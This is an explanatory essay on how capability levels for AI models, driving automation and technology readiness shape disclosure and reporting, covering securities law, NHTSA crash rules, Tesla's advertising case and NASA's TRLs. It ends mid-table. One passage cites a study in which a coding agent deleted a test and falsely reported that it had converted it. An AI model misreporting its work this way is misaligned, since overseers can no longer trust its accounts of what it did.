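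A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The US Supreme Court held in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that, for events that may never happen, courts should weigh both how likely the event is and how much it would matter. By that test, even a modest chance of crossing a threshold could be material if crossing might delay training or limit sales.

Companies can also be sued for describing something that has already happened as only a possibility. In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors pursue a claim that Alphabet, Google's parent company, had warned of possible security problems after discovering one. Anthropic's first draft warned that it might fail to notice an acceleration in time. A week later, the company added that this had happened before.

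Statements of opinion get more latitude, but the Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015) that an opinion in a registration statement can mislead if the company leaves out important facts about how it formed that opinion. If Anthropic had told investors only that none of its current models exceeded the threshold, while its own forecasts showed progress doubling, investors could have argued that the statement was accurate but misleading. Federal law also gives companies some protection when their forecasts turn out to be wrong, but not in an initial public offering.

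These rules may explain why Anthropic changed its position so quickly, and why it did so in the prospectus first. Liability under Section 11 depends on what the document said when it took effect, so the company had a strong reason to correct its drafts before then. The dates also fit two other explanations. METR's reports, which appeared between the first and second amendments, may have prompted the change, or Anthropic may simply have finished its analysis.

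Companies have more legal room to stay silent outside a registration statement. In *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that saying nothing about a subject doesn't by itself break the main federal rule against misleading investors, although a half-truth can. This could reward the wrong behaviour, because a lab that publishes thresholds and reports on them selectively takes more legal risk than one that never publishes any.

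#### The voice at the drive-through

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces these laws, has acted against companies that exaggerated what their AI could do. In January 2025 it settled a case with Presto Automation, a restaurant technology company whose product, Presto Voice, took drive-through orders. Presto had claimed that the product eliminated the need for people to take orders. The SEC found that the vast majority of orders handled by Presto's own version still needed human help. Presto also had not disclosed that another company supplied the speech recognition in its earlier units. Presto settled without admitting or denying the findings, and the SEC imposed no fine.

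In effect, Presto had overstated its product's level of autonomy. A company is less likely to be sued for understating an ability, because investors seldom complain that its technology is better than they thought. Safety thresholds are an exception, because crossing one brings extra security and reviews, and possibly delays. If Anthropic didn't disclose that it had crossed one, investors wouldn't know about these burdens and could overvalue its shares.

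### Declarations before the evidence was in

In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each declared a level before they had to, so companies don't always deny levels for as long as they can.

On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 protections against theft and misuse. It hadn't determined that the model had crossed the threshold for helping people make weapons, but unlike with earlier models, it couldn't rule this out. In July, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a product that could browse the web and carry out tasks, as High for biology, though it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. OpenAI reasoned the same way in August 2026, when it couldn't rule out that GPT-6 Astra was Critical for cyberattacks.

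In each case, the company added safeguards because it was uncertain. Both companies had promised something close to this in their policies, which suggests that a rule for doubtful cases can lead a company to act even when it is tempted to wait for one more test.

Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard eight days before activating that level, so it no longer had to protect its models against sophisticated insiders. It argued that the main danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that only a few employees would be able to steal one. That may be right, but the change also made the standard easier to meet on time.

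The company had also prepared for ASL-3, publishing its plans for the safeguards in October 2024. By contrast, it never fully specified ASL-4, and it abandoned that level before declaring that a model needed it. Companies may find it easier to declare a level early when the safeguards are nearly ready. Two levels at one company are too few to establish this, but whenever a lab reports that its model falls just short of a level, it would be worth checking whether the safeguards for that level were nearly ready.

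### Can a warning be an advertisement?

A company that declares its model dangerous also tells people that the model is powerful. 杨 (2026) made this point about the first amendment to Anthropic's prospectus in *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛*, an article on the Chinese news site DoNews. In 杨's view, the disclosure gave Anthropic a basis for stressing its technical lead and also warned investors that new safety constraints could affect its business. The article also reported that Anthropic had no plans to let Claude design and build its successors without substantial human oversight, even if that became technically possible.

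In November, Anthropic put the news among the risks in a long prospectus and didn't announce it separately, which suggests that publicity wasn't its main aim. The pattern doesn't look like plain concealment either, since the prospectus was for one of the largest share sales ever attempted and many people were likely to read it.

The best sign of whether a company means a warning is what it gives up. OpenAI restricted Astra's hacking abilities and accepted that this would frustrate some legitimate customers. Anthropic gave up less with its November declaration than it would have under its old policy, which required at least ASL-4 security and could have forced it to stop training or releasing its best models in the middle of its share sale. Dropping that requirement in February made the threshold a weaker restraint, but it also gave Anthropic less reason to deny having crossed it.

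## What did the SAE driving levels do to measurement and disclosure?

SAE International, formerly the Society of Automotive Engineers, first published its levels of driving automation in January 2014. The levels began as a shared vocabulary but gained legal consequences when US regulators based crash-reporting duties on them.

The document that defines them is called J3016. The current edition, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), dates from September. Four questions separate its six levels:

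| Level | Who steers and controls speed? | Who watches the road? | Who takes over if the system can't cope? | Where can it operate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | System does one, driver does the other | Driver | Driver | Limited conditions |
| 2 | System does both, with the driver's help when needed | Driver | Driver | Limited conditions |
| 3 | System | System | Driver, after an alert or an obvious fault | Limited conditions |
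| 4 | System | System | System | Limited conditions |
| 5 | System | System | System | Wherever people can drive |

Engineers call the "limited conditions" the operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds and weather the manufacturer designed the system for. A level 4 taxi might work only in one city and only when it isn't snowing.

The biggest change for the driver comes between levels 2 and 3. If a lorry ahead sheds a tyre, a level 2 driver is supposed to have seen it already. A level 3 driver may be reading email, and the car has to deal with the tyre or alert the driver in time to take over.

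An SAE level applies to the feature in use, not to the whole car, so the same car can be at level 2 on the motorway and at level 0 once the driver switches the feature off. SAE reworded its short descriptions of the levels in September to make the differences clearer, but told readers that the longer definitions take precedence. OpenAI, by contrast, never settled which wording of its own levels takes precedence.

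### Who decides a car's level?

A passage of J3016 reproduced on Alibaba Cloud's developer site makes the manufacturer responsible for determining how the system operates, "including the level of driving automation". Outsiders can't always work out the level without the manufacturer's help. *Automated Vehicle Research for Enhanced Safety*, which developed a method for classifying features, noted that anyone using the method would need the manufacturer's description of how to use the feature properly.

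Two companies could therefore install identical software and end up at different levels. If one tells drivers to watch the road at all times and the other designs its product so that drivers can look away until the car alerts them, the first company's feature is at level 2 and the second's is at level 3. The second company might be reckless, but its feature would still be at level 3, because J3016 assigns roles by the system's design, not by how well anyone performs them. Similarly, a driver who ignores the road while using adaptive cruise control still has the role of driver.

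SAE says that J3016 is not a safety standard. It couldn't be one, because a car can become more dangerous while its level stays the same. In a hypothetical case, a level 2 system makes a dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles and the driver catches 99 out of 100 of them, so one gets through every million miles. An update then reduces the system's mistakes to one every 50,000 miles, but the driver gets bored and catches only 90 out of 100. One mistake now gets through every 500,000 miles, so the car is twice as dangerous even though its software is better and it is still level 2.

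### How levels came to decide what companies report

California was the first to collect a lot of data. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) required companies testing autonomous vehicles (levels 3 to 5) on public roads to report their "disengagements" each year. These were occasions when the self-driving system failed or the test driver had to take control for safety. The companies also reported how far they had driven, so anyone could calculate a rate. For 2018, Waymo reported about 11,000 miles per disengagement and Apple about one.

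Newspapers ranked companies by these rates, though the rates depended heavily on how a company tested its cars as well as how well the cars drove. A company could improve its figure by testing on quiet suburban roads. It could also tell its test drivers to wait longer before grabbing the wheel, which would make the tests more dangerous. Kyle Vogt, a co-founder of the self-driving company Cruise, had an interest in the matter, but he was right to complain about this in his 2020 essay *The Disengagement Myth*.

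Level 2 features fell outside the reporting requirement. Tesla's lawyers told the DMV in 2020 that the feature it was developing for city streets was at level 2, so Tesla didn't have to report how often its drivers intervened. It is not documented whether Tesla chose the design to avoid reporting, and the classification did fit the instructions it gave drivers.

The federal government took a wider view. Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required named companies to report certain crashes that happen while a system at levels 2 to 5 is in use, or within 30 seconds of its use. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) took effect in June 2025 and sets different duties for different levels:

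| Result of the crash | Level 2 | Levels 3 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, an airbag going off, or a collision involving a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| A vehicle is towed away, with none of the above | No report | Report within five days |
| Only property damage, probably over $1,000 | No report | Monthly report |

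Companies with systems at levels 3 to 5 must also report some crashes that cause less damage. A company that doesn't comply can be fined up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

If a car hits a bollard and has to be towed, but nobody is hurt and no airbags deploy, the public learns about the crash only if the driving feature was at level 3 or above. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* justifies the stricter rule for these levels by the greater automation and the absence of drivers. That is a sensible way to decide which systems to watch most closely, but it makes the two sets of crash figures very hard to compare. For example, a level 2 fleet and a level 4 fleet might each have 100 crashes, of which 5 cause injuries, 15 only require a tow truck and 80 cause a few thousand dollars of damage. The level 2 fleet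 would file 5 reports and the level 4 fleet would file 100.

The 2025 amendment widened this gap in one respect by dropping the requirement to report level 2 tow-aways. It also relaxed duties at the higher levels by introducing the $1,000 threshold, moving less serious crashes to monthly reports and no longer requiring companies to file when they had nothing new to report. The law firm Sidley, in *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*, concluded that the amendment significantly eased some of the obligations but kept the order's basic structure.

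#### What the federal figures can't show

NHTSA doesn't require companies to report how many vehicles they have or how far those vehicles travel, so its data give crash counts, not crash rates. A company with ten crashes in a million miles would look better than one with twenty crashes in a hundred million miles, even though its crash rate is fifty times higher.

The counts also depend on how much a company knows about its cars' crashes. Level 2 cars mostly belong to private owners, and some can't send detailed data back to the manufacturer. If an owner doesn't mention that the driver-assistance feature was on, the crash may never reach NHTSA. A company whose cars transmit a lot of data can learn of a crash almost immediately and has to report it, so better monitoring can make its record look worse.

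Companies can ask NHTSA to keep confidential the system's version, the written account of the crash and whether the car was inside its operational design domain. The last matters because operating conditions are part of what defines a level. Without that information, a reader can't tell whether a system failed under the conditions it was designed for or was operating outside them. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) describes a fatal crash in which Tesla's redacted data confirmed that driver assistance was engaged.

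The order sensibly addresses two ways of gaming a level. NHTSA classifies a prototype by what the finished system is meant to do, so a company can't escape the stricter rules by putting a safety driver in it. The legal definitions also refer to a particular edition of J3016, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), so reporting duties didn't change automatically when SAE revised the standard this September.

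#### California's new rules

California adopted broader rules on 28 April 2026. They expand collision reporting and require data on miles travelled, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Companies must also report system failures, hard braking and vehicles that get stuck, according to CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking*. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) reports that they also make the permit process more rigorous and require a safety case.

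These measures capture more of a car's behaviour than a disengagement count does. A car can brake hard for a plastic bag, or block an ambulance, without a disengagement or a crash. But the rules still apply only to vehicles that count as autonomous, so they don't cover a level 2 car that brakes for the same bag.

The DMV has given itself some room to question a manufacturer's classification. Its *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* lists evidence it might use to decide whether a vehicle is autonomous, including demonstrations, reports from other regulators and media coverage. Such evidence could be important if a company's advertising contradicts its paperwork.

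### "Full Self-Driving" at level 2

Tesla has sold driver-assistance software as "Autopilot" since 2014 and as "Full Self-Driving" since 2016. Both are level 2, which means the driver has to watch the road and is responsible for the car, however rarely they touch the wheel. TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026) points out that those owners are still legally in control.

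Tesla's July 2026 page *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Helps a Customer Maintain Independence* describes a 93-year-old woman who can now drive herself to appointments and visit her son 400 miles away. A footnote on the same page says that the driver must be ready to take over at any time and that "the vehicle is not autonomous". In *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer*, Osmonbekov (2026) points out that the people who need the system most may be the least able to supervise it.

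#### The California case

In November 2023 the DMV accused Tesla of misleading advertising. It objected to the two names and to a sentence on Tesla's website about trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat".

Tesla first argued that the DMV had known about the names for years without acting, and that the case violated the company's right to free speech, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla's response to the DMV's false-advertising allegations* (2023). At a hearing in June 2024, its lawyers added that Tesla's disclosures made clear that drivers had to supervise. They also argued that "capability" meant the cars would be able to drive themselves after future software updates, as Claims Journal's *Tesla Must Face Autopilot False Ad Claims by California DMV* (2024) reported.

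That last argument seems to conflict with the federal rule on prototypes. If a Tesla is a self-driving car awaiting an update, one could argue that it is an unfinished level 4 system and should face the stricter reporting rules. Tesla could answer that it sells a finished product for drivers who pay attention, and that a later product will be a different one. Regulators have treated the system as level 2. Still, a company gets some benefit from telling customers what its product will become while describing its current abilities to regulators.

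An administrative law judge heard the case in July 2025 and proposed suspending Tesla's licences to manufacture and sell cars in California for 30 days. On 16 December the DMV agreed that the names were misleading but reduced the penalty. According to California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), the department permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to fix its use of "Autopilot" before the sales suspension took effect.

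Tesla stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing, and had already changed "Full Self-Driving Capability" to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". In *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026), the DMV confirmed on 17 February that it would not suspend either of Tesla's licences. Although Tesla complied, it also asked a Los Angeles court to throw out the order, Konnath (2026) reported in *Tesla Says Calif. DMV 'Baselessly' Called It A False Advertiser*.

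The case changed some words in Tesla's advertising but not the system's level or Tesla's reporting requirements. Tesla still has to file federal crash reports, and it still doesn't have to tell California how often its customers intervene.

#### Other courts and countries

Germany's transport ministry also called the name "Full Self-Driving" misleading, and Tesla now sells the system in Europe as "Tesla Assisted Driving". Lambert (2026), in *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*, found that little else had changed. The new German page is a translation of the American one, including a claim that the system is seven times safer than human drivers. In a footnote, Tesla says the comparison is with an estimated US average. The name change was part of a deal in which the ministry is backing Tesla's push for approval across the EU.

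American customers have had less success. In October 2026 a federal appeals court ruled that drivers could no longer sue Tesla as a class for allegedly deceiving them into believing its cars could fully drive themselves. The court found no proof that every member of the class had seen the same statement on Tesla's website about the cars' hardware, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes*. The ruling didn't settle whether Tesla had deceived anyone, and the drivers have asked the full court to reconsider.

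Tesla is still working towards the product that the name "Full Self-Driving" describes. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones*, reported in October that customers' cars would get an unsupervised version no earlier than the second quarter of 2027, and only if they joined Tesla's small robotaxi fleet in limited areas.

### Do the names mislead drivers?

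Tesla complained in its court filing that the DMV had called no consumers as witnesses and had relied almost entirely on a law professor, according to KFI AM 640's *Tesla Sues California DMV Over Self-Driving Ad Dispute* (2026). Tesla also said nobody could buy or use the features without seeing repeated statements that they didn't make the car autonomous. Two studies by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by US insurers, provide some of the missing evidence about consumers.

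For the first, published in 2019, Eric Teoh surveyed more than 2,000 drivers about five level 2 systems. The drivers heard the name of a system but not who made it or what it did. When the name was "Autopilot", 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel. No more than 33% thought so for any of the other four names, which included "Super Cruise" and "ProPILOT Assist". About 6% thought it would be safe to nap while using Autopilot, compared with 3% for the others.

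The survey gave drivers only a name, so it isolates the effect of the name quite well. For the same reason, it can't show what happens after an owner has read the warnings, which is what Tesla's defence is about.

The second study, from 2022, asked about 600 regular users of three systems how they behaved. About 53% of Super Cruise users said they were comfortable treating their car as self-driving, as did 42% of Autopilot users and 12% of ProPILOT Assist users. These people owned the cars and had presumably seen the warnings, so disclaimers clearly aren't enough to stop drivers from treating their cars as self-driving. The name can't be the whole explanation either, since the share was highest for Super Cruise. General Motors designed Super Cruise for hands-free driving, and people may learn from experience that the car can drive without their help.

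Neither study tested "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" or the SAE numbers. I would guess that few owners know their car's level, in which case the number can't mislead or help them.

### Carmakers that tried level 3

Mercedes-Benz and BMW reached higher levels on the scale than Tesla while promising much less. In late 2023, Mercedes became the first carmaker to offer a level 3 system in the United States, as Dnistran recounts in *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead*. At level 3, the manufacturer is liable while the system drives, according to S&P Global (2026).

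Both companies have now retreated. Mercedes shelved its system in January 2026, and BMW decided to drop its own from the updated 7 Series. The figures in electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026) show what BMW's customers get instead:

| | BMW's level 3 system | Its level 2 replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Price | €6,000 | Expected to be about €1,450 |
| Top speed | 60 km/h | 130 km/h |
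| Hands off the wheel? | Yes | Yes, on motorways |
| Eyes off the road? | Yes | No |

The lower level is cheaper and works at more than twice the speed. This makes sense because the driver is watching the road again, so the car no longer needs to be good enough to do without them. The levels describe how the driver and the car divide the work, and a customer who took them for grades of quality would be baffled by the lower level's advantages.

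Liability probably played a part, and in the simple incentive model it would be a large cost that starts at level 3. S&P Global considers it the reason carmakers favour advanced level 2 systems. BMW instead cited limited benefit to customers and weak demand, according to heise's *Autonomous Driving*. The system also needed expensive laser sensors. These explanations are hard to separate, because a company that must pay for crashes has good reason to fit expensive sensors and keep the speed down, and both put customers off.

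Carmakers now advertise "level 2+" and "level 2++", although J3016 has no intermediate levels, as one of the standard's defenders told Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021). These labels suggest progress towards level 3 without committing carmakers to its obligations.

### What Waymo publishes

Waymo's taxis carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, which puts them at level 4. The company publishes both the miles they drive and their injury crashes, so outsiders can calculate the crash rates that the federal data lack. Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, through June 2026, found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had, as Fortune reported in November.

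This is far more informative than "level 4", but it is Waymo's own analysis, and the result depends on which human drivers count as comparable. It is also weaker evidence about deaths. At the US average of roughly 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles, one would expect only about three deaths over that distance, so a single bad crash changes the comparison a lot.

A fleet with a good average safety record can also have a specific fault. Federal regulators are investigating nearly 2,900 Waymo cars because reports of them illegally passing stopped school buses continued after a software fix, according to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026). Passing a stopped school bus is dangerous but usually injures nobody, so it wouldn't appear in Waymo's injury figures or in a crash report. Regulators needed another source of information to find it.

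### Should something replace the levels?

Some critics want descriptions that make drivers' duties clear. In 2023, Amnon Shashua and Shai Shalev-Shwartz of Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance technology, proposed classifying cars by whether the driver's hands must be on the wheel, whether their eyes must be on the road and whether the car needs a driver at all. Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, has proposed four modes based on the responsibilities that people keep: assistive, supervised, automated and autonomous.

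"Eyes on, hands off" is easier to act on than "level 2". It also distinguishes products that J3016 groups together. A system that needs a hand on the wheel and one that handles 95% of somebody's trips can both be level 2, with the same federal reporting duties.

The standard's defender in *Autonomous Vehicle Engineering* conceded that J3016 is only a convention and could have been different, but argued that it is comprehensive and coherent, and that without it people would have lacked the vocabulary to argue about it. *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024) similarly argues that the standard gave engineers common terms and later took more account of people's roles.

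The defence is persuasive about the vocabulary. The confusion over Tesla came from its product names, and regulators could explain what was wrong with them partly because J3016 existed. The trouble with reporting arose because regulators attached different duties to different levels, which would have caused much the same problem with Koopman's modes or Mobileye's.

None of these schemes measures how well a car drives. NHTSA is planning a separate rule for that. According to the Office of Management and Budget's summary, the agency will first ask for public comment on how to assess automated driving, and expects to identify abilities it can check with objective, repeatable tests. It also wants metrics that predict and track safety outcomes. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that the government is developing requirements for how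 these vehicles behave on the road. If that works, the tests will show whether a car does well the part of the driving that its level assigns to it rather than to a person.

### What carries over to AI?

J3016 could support legal duties because it defines roles and conditions that someone can check. An inspector can read the manual, see whether the car tells the driver to watch the road and find out where the feature switches itself off. OpenAI's level 3 gives an inspector much less to work with:

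| Question | J3016, level 4 | OpenAI's level 3, "Agents" |
|---|---|---|
| Who does the work? | The system | The system |
| Who watches for mistakes? | The system | Not stated |
| Who takes over when something fails? | The system | Not stated |
| Under what conditions does this apply? | Those the manufacturer defines | Not stated |

An AI company could answer these questions for a particular product. It might say that its coding agent can edit one project's files but not release them, that a developer must approve each change, and that the agent stops if a test fails twice. A customer could check all of this without deciding whether the agent is an "innovator". The user roles that Feng and colleagues propose already cover part of such a description.

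Levels for AI agents would also have the same reporting problems. If a regulator required incident reports only for agents that work unsupervised, a company could avoid reporting by adding an "approve" button, even if its customers clicked it without reading anything. Requiring reports of the same serious incidents for every agent, along with the number of tasks completed, would close that loophole and provide the equivalent of the mileage missing from the driving reports.

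Driving is an easier case in other ways. A car does one task, whereas an agent might book a flight and then rewrite a payroll system, with a different person responsible for each. Crashes also tend to leave evidence, such as a dented door, an insurance claim or a police report. The coding agent in Zhang's study left no such evidence when it deleted a test and said it had converted it.

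## What did technology readiness levels do to measurement and disclosure?

Technology readiness levels (TRLs) run from 1, for a basic principle, to 9, for proven use. A technology must work in increasingly realistic tests to move up the scale, whereas a driving feature's SAE level depends on how its manufacturer designed it.

The scale comes from NASA, where researchers and mission planners often disagreed about whether a technology was ready to fly. Lab to Market Leadership's podcast episode *From NASA to Startups* credits Stan Sadin with joining the words "technology readiness" and "levels" in the mid-1970s. Sadin and two colleagues published a seven-level version in 1989. John Mankins, who had added levels 8 and 9, wrote the first detailed definitions in *Technology Readiness Levels* (1995), a NASA white paper.

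The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, later described the evidence needed for each level. The table combines Mankins's definitions with the hardware evidence in GAO's *Technology Readiness Assessment Guide* (2020).

| Level | What has happened | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Researchers have observed the basic principles | Published research |
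| 2 | Someone has worked out an application | Publications that outline and analyse it |
| 3 | Experiments support the concept | Laboratory measurements, compared with predictions |
| 4 | The basic parts work together in a laboratory | Bench results, with an estimate of how far they fall short of the final system |
| 5 | The parts work in a relevant environment | Results under simulated operating conditions |
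| 6 | A prototype works in a relevant environment | Tests of a prototype close to its final performance, weight and volume |
| 7 | A prototype works in the real environment | Test results from that environment |
| 8 | The finished system passes its tests | Results across the expected range of conditions |
| 9 | The finished system succeeds in use | Reports from operations |

A "relevant environment" reproduces the most important and most stressful parts of the real one.

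### From the laboratory to orbit

Suppose researchers find a material that turns sunlight into electricity unusually well. They publish their measurements (level 1), and an engineer proposes using it on satellites (level 2). A small cell then produces about as much power as the theory predicts (level 3), and a dozen cells wired together on a bench can run a simple circuit (level 4).

Mankins illustrates level 5 with a new solar material. Engineers build it into a real array, connect the power supplies and supporting structure, and test it in a vacuum chamber with artificial sunlight and realistic temperatures. If the cells crack when the chamber cools, then however efficient they were on the bench, the technology stays at level 4.

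To reach level 6, a prototype panel close to its final size and weight then has to pass similar tests. Some technologies have to fly in space to reach this level. Mankins gives the example of a radiator that sheds heat through droplets of liquid, because only space combines the weightlessness, vacuum and temperatures that determine whether it works. The solar panel first flies at level 7, on a test satellite. It reaches level 8 when the finished satellite passes its tests and level 9 when that satellite works in orbit.

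The same panel would drop below level 9 if engineers put it on a probe to Jupiter, where sunlight is much weaker, because NASA's guidance reserves level 9 for an identical unit in an identical environment.

TRLs are an ordinal scale because the steps between levels are far from equal. Mankins estimated that reaching level 4 costs several times as much as reaching level 3, and that reaching level 5 costs several times as much as reaching level 4. Level 8 is usually the most expensive, and level 9 costs less.

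### How the levels came to control money

*Technology Readiness Levels at 40* (Olechowski, Eppinger and Joglekar, 2015) reports that the US Department of Defense has required TRLs in new procurement programmes since 2001. The department expected technologies to reach levels 4, 6 and 7 at three successive decision points. According to GAO (2020), the law also required an independent review before a major weapons programme could enter full development. An official then had to certify, based on that review, that the technology had worked in a relevant environment.

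In 2013, the International Organization for Standardization published ISO 16290, which defines technology readiness levels (TRLs) for space systems and sets criteria for assessing them. The European Commission then used TRLs to help decide which projects were eligible for funding from Horizon 2020, its research programme for 2014 to 2020.

The scale also gave legislators something specific to ask for. In 2010, GAO found that the US Department of Energy couldn't tell policymakers how far two technologies for cutting carbon dioxide emissions had progressed, because it had no standard way of assessing or describing their maturity. GAO recommended that the department develop standard benchmarks and report the results to Congress.

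### Does maturity prevent overruns?

GAO's *Best Practices* (1999) examined 23 technologies from six successful companies and five weapons programmes. Programmes whose key technologies were at readiness levels 6 to 8 when the programme began were meeting their cost, schedule and performance goals, while those that accepted technologies at level 5 or below had significant overruns.

| Product | Levels of key technologies at the start | Cost growth | Delay |
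|---|---|---|---|
| Comanche helicopter | 3 to 5 | 101% | 120% |
| Brilliant anti-armour munition | 2 to 3 | 88% | 62% |
| Hughes HS-702 satellite | 6 | None | None |
| Jaguar car | 8 | None | None |

The satellite depended on new solar cells, and Hughes waited more than ten years for them to mature before developing the satellite. The last column doesn't include those years, which accounts for part of the advantage of waiting.

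GAO recommended reaching roughly level 7 before committing to develop and produce a weapon. Its later guide accepts level 6 in special cases, such as spacecraft, which may be impractical to test in their real environment.

The 1999 comparison is weaker than it looks in the table. GAO chose companies known for their success, and the managers rated their technologies' starting levels after learning the outcomes of many of the projects. The Comanche also suffered from changes to its scope and funding. But Olechowski and colleagues cite a larger study of 62 defence programmes that found a similar pattern. Programmes that began system development at level 7 or above finished practically on time and on budget, while the others averaged 32% growth in development costs and a delay of 20 months. Ambitious programmes may be more likely both to need immature technology and to overrun for other reasons,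 so the level probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

Olechowski and colleagues also cite a study that found no significant correlation between formal readiness assessments and programme performance. Both findings could be right, because an assessment can't help if managers go ahead regardless. The US Army had spent five years and $12 billion on Future Combat Systems, a planned network of 14 weapon systems, when GAO reported in 2008 that 42 of its 44 critical technologies were still immature. The programme ended in 2011.

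Organisations can also waive a required level. At BP, a waiver needed the signatures of 15 people, including engineers, vice presidents and independent verifiers, so there was at least a record of who had accepted the risk.

### Who checks the level?

GAO recommends that three to five experts from outside the programme assess its technologies before a major decision. They should sign statements of independence, interview the people who ran the tests and check that the test conditions were realistic enough. If the programme's manager disagrees with a rating, the report should include both views and the evidence for each. GAO's experts estimated that a rating stays current for only one to six months.

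The US Navy did something like this in 2019 for a new radar-jamming system. Two contractors built prototypes and assessed their own technology, then an independent Navy team examined the self-assessments along with further evidence. The team confirmed that the technology was available, and the Navy used the result in planning its purchase.

Even a careful readiness assessment can miss problems in technologies it doesn't cover. Assessors usually rate only "critical" technologies, which are those the system needs in order to work and that are new or used in a new way. In 2015 the Navy assessed the Columbia class, a $126 billion programme to build 12 nuclear-armed submarines, but left out several technologies that GAO considered critical. GAO warned that Congress might not have known the full risks when it committed more money. An AI company that tests its model thoroughly for some dangers but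 leaves out others could mislead readers in the same way, even if every result it publishes is accurate.

### Integration and the next step

Olechowski and colleagues interviewed staff at seven organisations, including NASA, BP and Google, and identified 15 problems with how people use the levels. In a follow-up study, *A Survey of Technology Readiness Level Users* (2016), Tomaschek, Olechowski and colleagues repeatedly asked 113 experienced users to pick the most and least serious problem from sets of five. Each problem appeared five times per person, so its average score could range from −5 to 5.

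Users ranked integration as the most serious problem. They chose it as most serious 237 times and as least serious 30 times, for a score of (237 − 30) / 113 ≈ 1.83. Immature connections between parts came second, with a score of 1.47. Two components can each work in separate tests and still not fit together. The ranking mostly reflects the views of large aerospace and defence organisations, where such problems are especially common.

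Some experts reply that the scale already covers integration, because its higher levels require a technology to work as part of a larger system. Others have proposed separate integration levels and a formula that combines them with TRLs into a score for the whole system. Engineers at the tractor maker John Deere tried the formula and gave up because the maths didn't work, one of them told Olechowski and colleagues.

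GAO recommends the simpler rule of giving a group of technologies the level of its least mature member. If three parts are at levels 9, 9 and 3, the group is at level 3. The average would be 7, which would meet GAO's usual standard despite the part at level 3. Unlike the average, the lowest level also passes Stevens's test for ordinal scales.

The rule can still cause needless alarm. A manager at BP described how a blowout preventer, which seals an oil well in an emergency, fell to level 3 because its new valves hadn't yet operated under the sea. He said this kind of drop alarms management, but a pressure-chamber test could quickly raise the valves to level 5, while another part at level 3 might need ten years of research. Engineers have developed extra scales to rate how hard the next step will be, but Olechowski and colleagues found that even NASA didn't use such measures consistently.

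### What happens when funding depends on the level?

An engineering manager at John Deere told Olechowski and colleagues that "inevitably the person who favors the technology will interpret the TRL higher". That person may also be the only one who knows the technology well enough to rate it. According to GAO's guide, contractors may also be too optimistic about maturity, especially before they win a contract, and programme managers may accept immature technology because its promised performance helps them get funding. In 2002, GAO found that the Army had overestimated the maturity of critical technologies for the Crusader, a new artillery system.

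These sources support the claim that inflation happens, but they don't measure how often. Users in the survey gave subjective ratings a score of 0.15, far below integration. That may mean inflation is a smaller problem, or that people seldom notice it in their own ratings.

Money can also distort decisions without anyone misreporting a level. GAO found that the Pentagon typically stopped funding its research organisations' work on a technology at about level 5, so the technology often had to join a weapons programme to get money for further work. This gave people a reason to move a technology forward even when everyone knew it was immature. Ford avoided some of this pressure by letting its product managers refuse a technology. The Jaguar team, for example, rejected a night-vision system at level 8 because it cost too much.

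A funding rule can reward a low rating. If a grant pays for work that takes a technology from level 4 to level 6, an applicant whose prototype is already at level 6 has a reason to call it level 4. AI companies face a similar choice between claiming a level to attract investors and denying one that would require safeguards.

#### Europe's broader definitions

Mihály Héder argued in his 2017 article *From NASA to EU* that the scale became less concrete and less sophisticated as it spread beyond space programmes. The EU's Horizon 2020 programme defined each level in about one line. Its level 7, a prototype demonstration in an operational environment, is fairly clear for a satellite part but less clear for teaching software, where the environment could be one volunteer's classroom or a whole school system.

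One reply is that a funder who supports batteries, vaccines and software needs wording that covers all of them. GAO also encourages organisations to adapt the definitions to their own work. But adapted levels are harder to compare, and the engineering company Alstom ended up with at least three versions across its divisions. A funder could keep the common wording and publish examples of acceptable tests for each field, which would address much of Héder's objection.

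### Readiness levels for machine learning

Machine learning poses a particular problem for the original scale because a model can work well in a test and then fail when its users, or the data they give it, change. *Technology Readiness Levels for AI & ML* (Lavin and Renard, 2020) proposed an adapted scale. A larger team developed it further in *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems* (Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2021), and *Nature Communications* published the framework in 2022.

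| Level | Work | Review |
|---|---|---|
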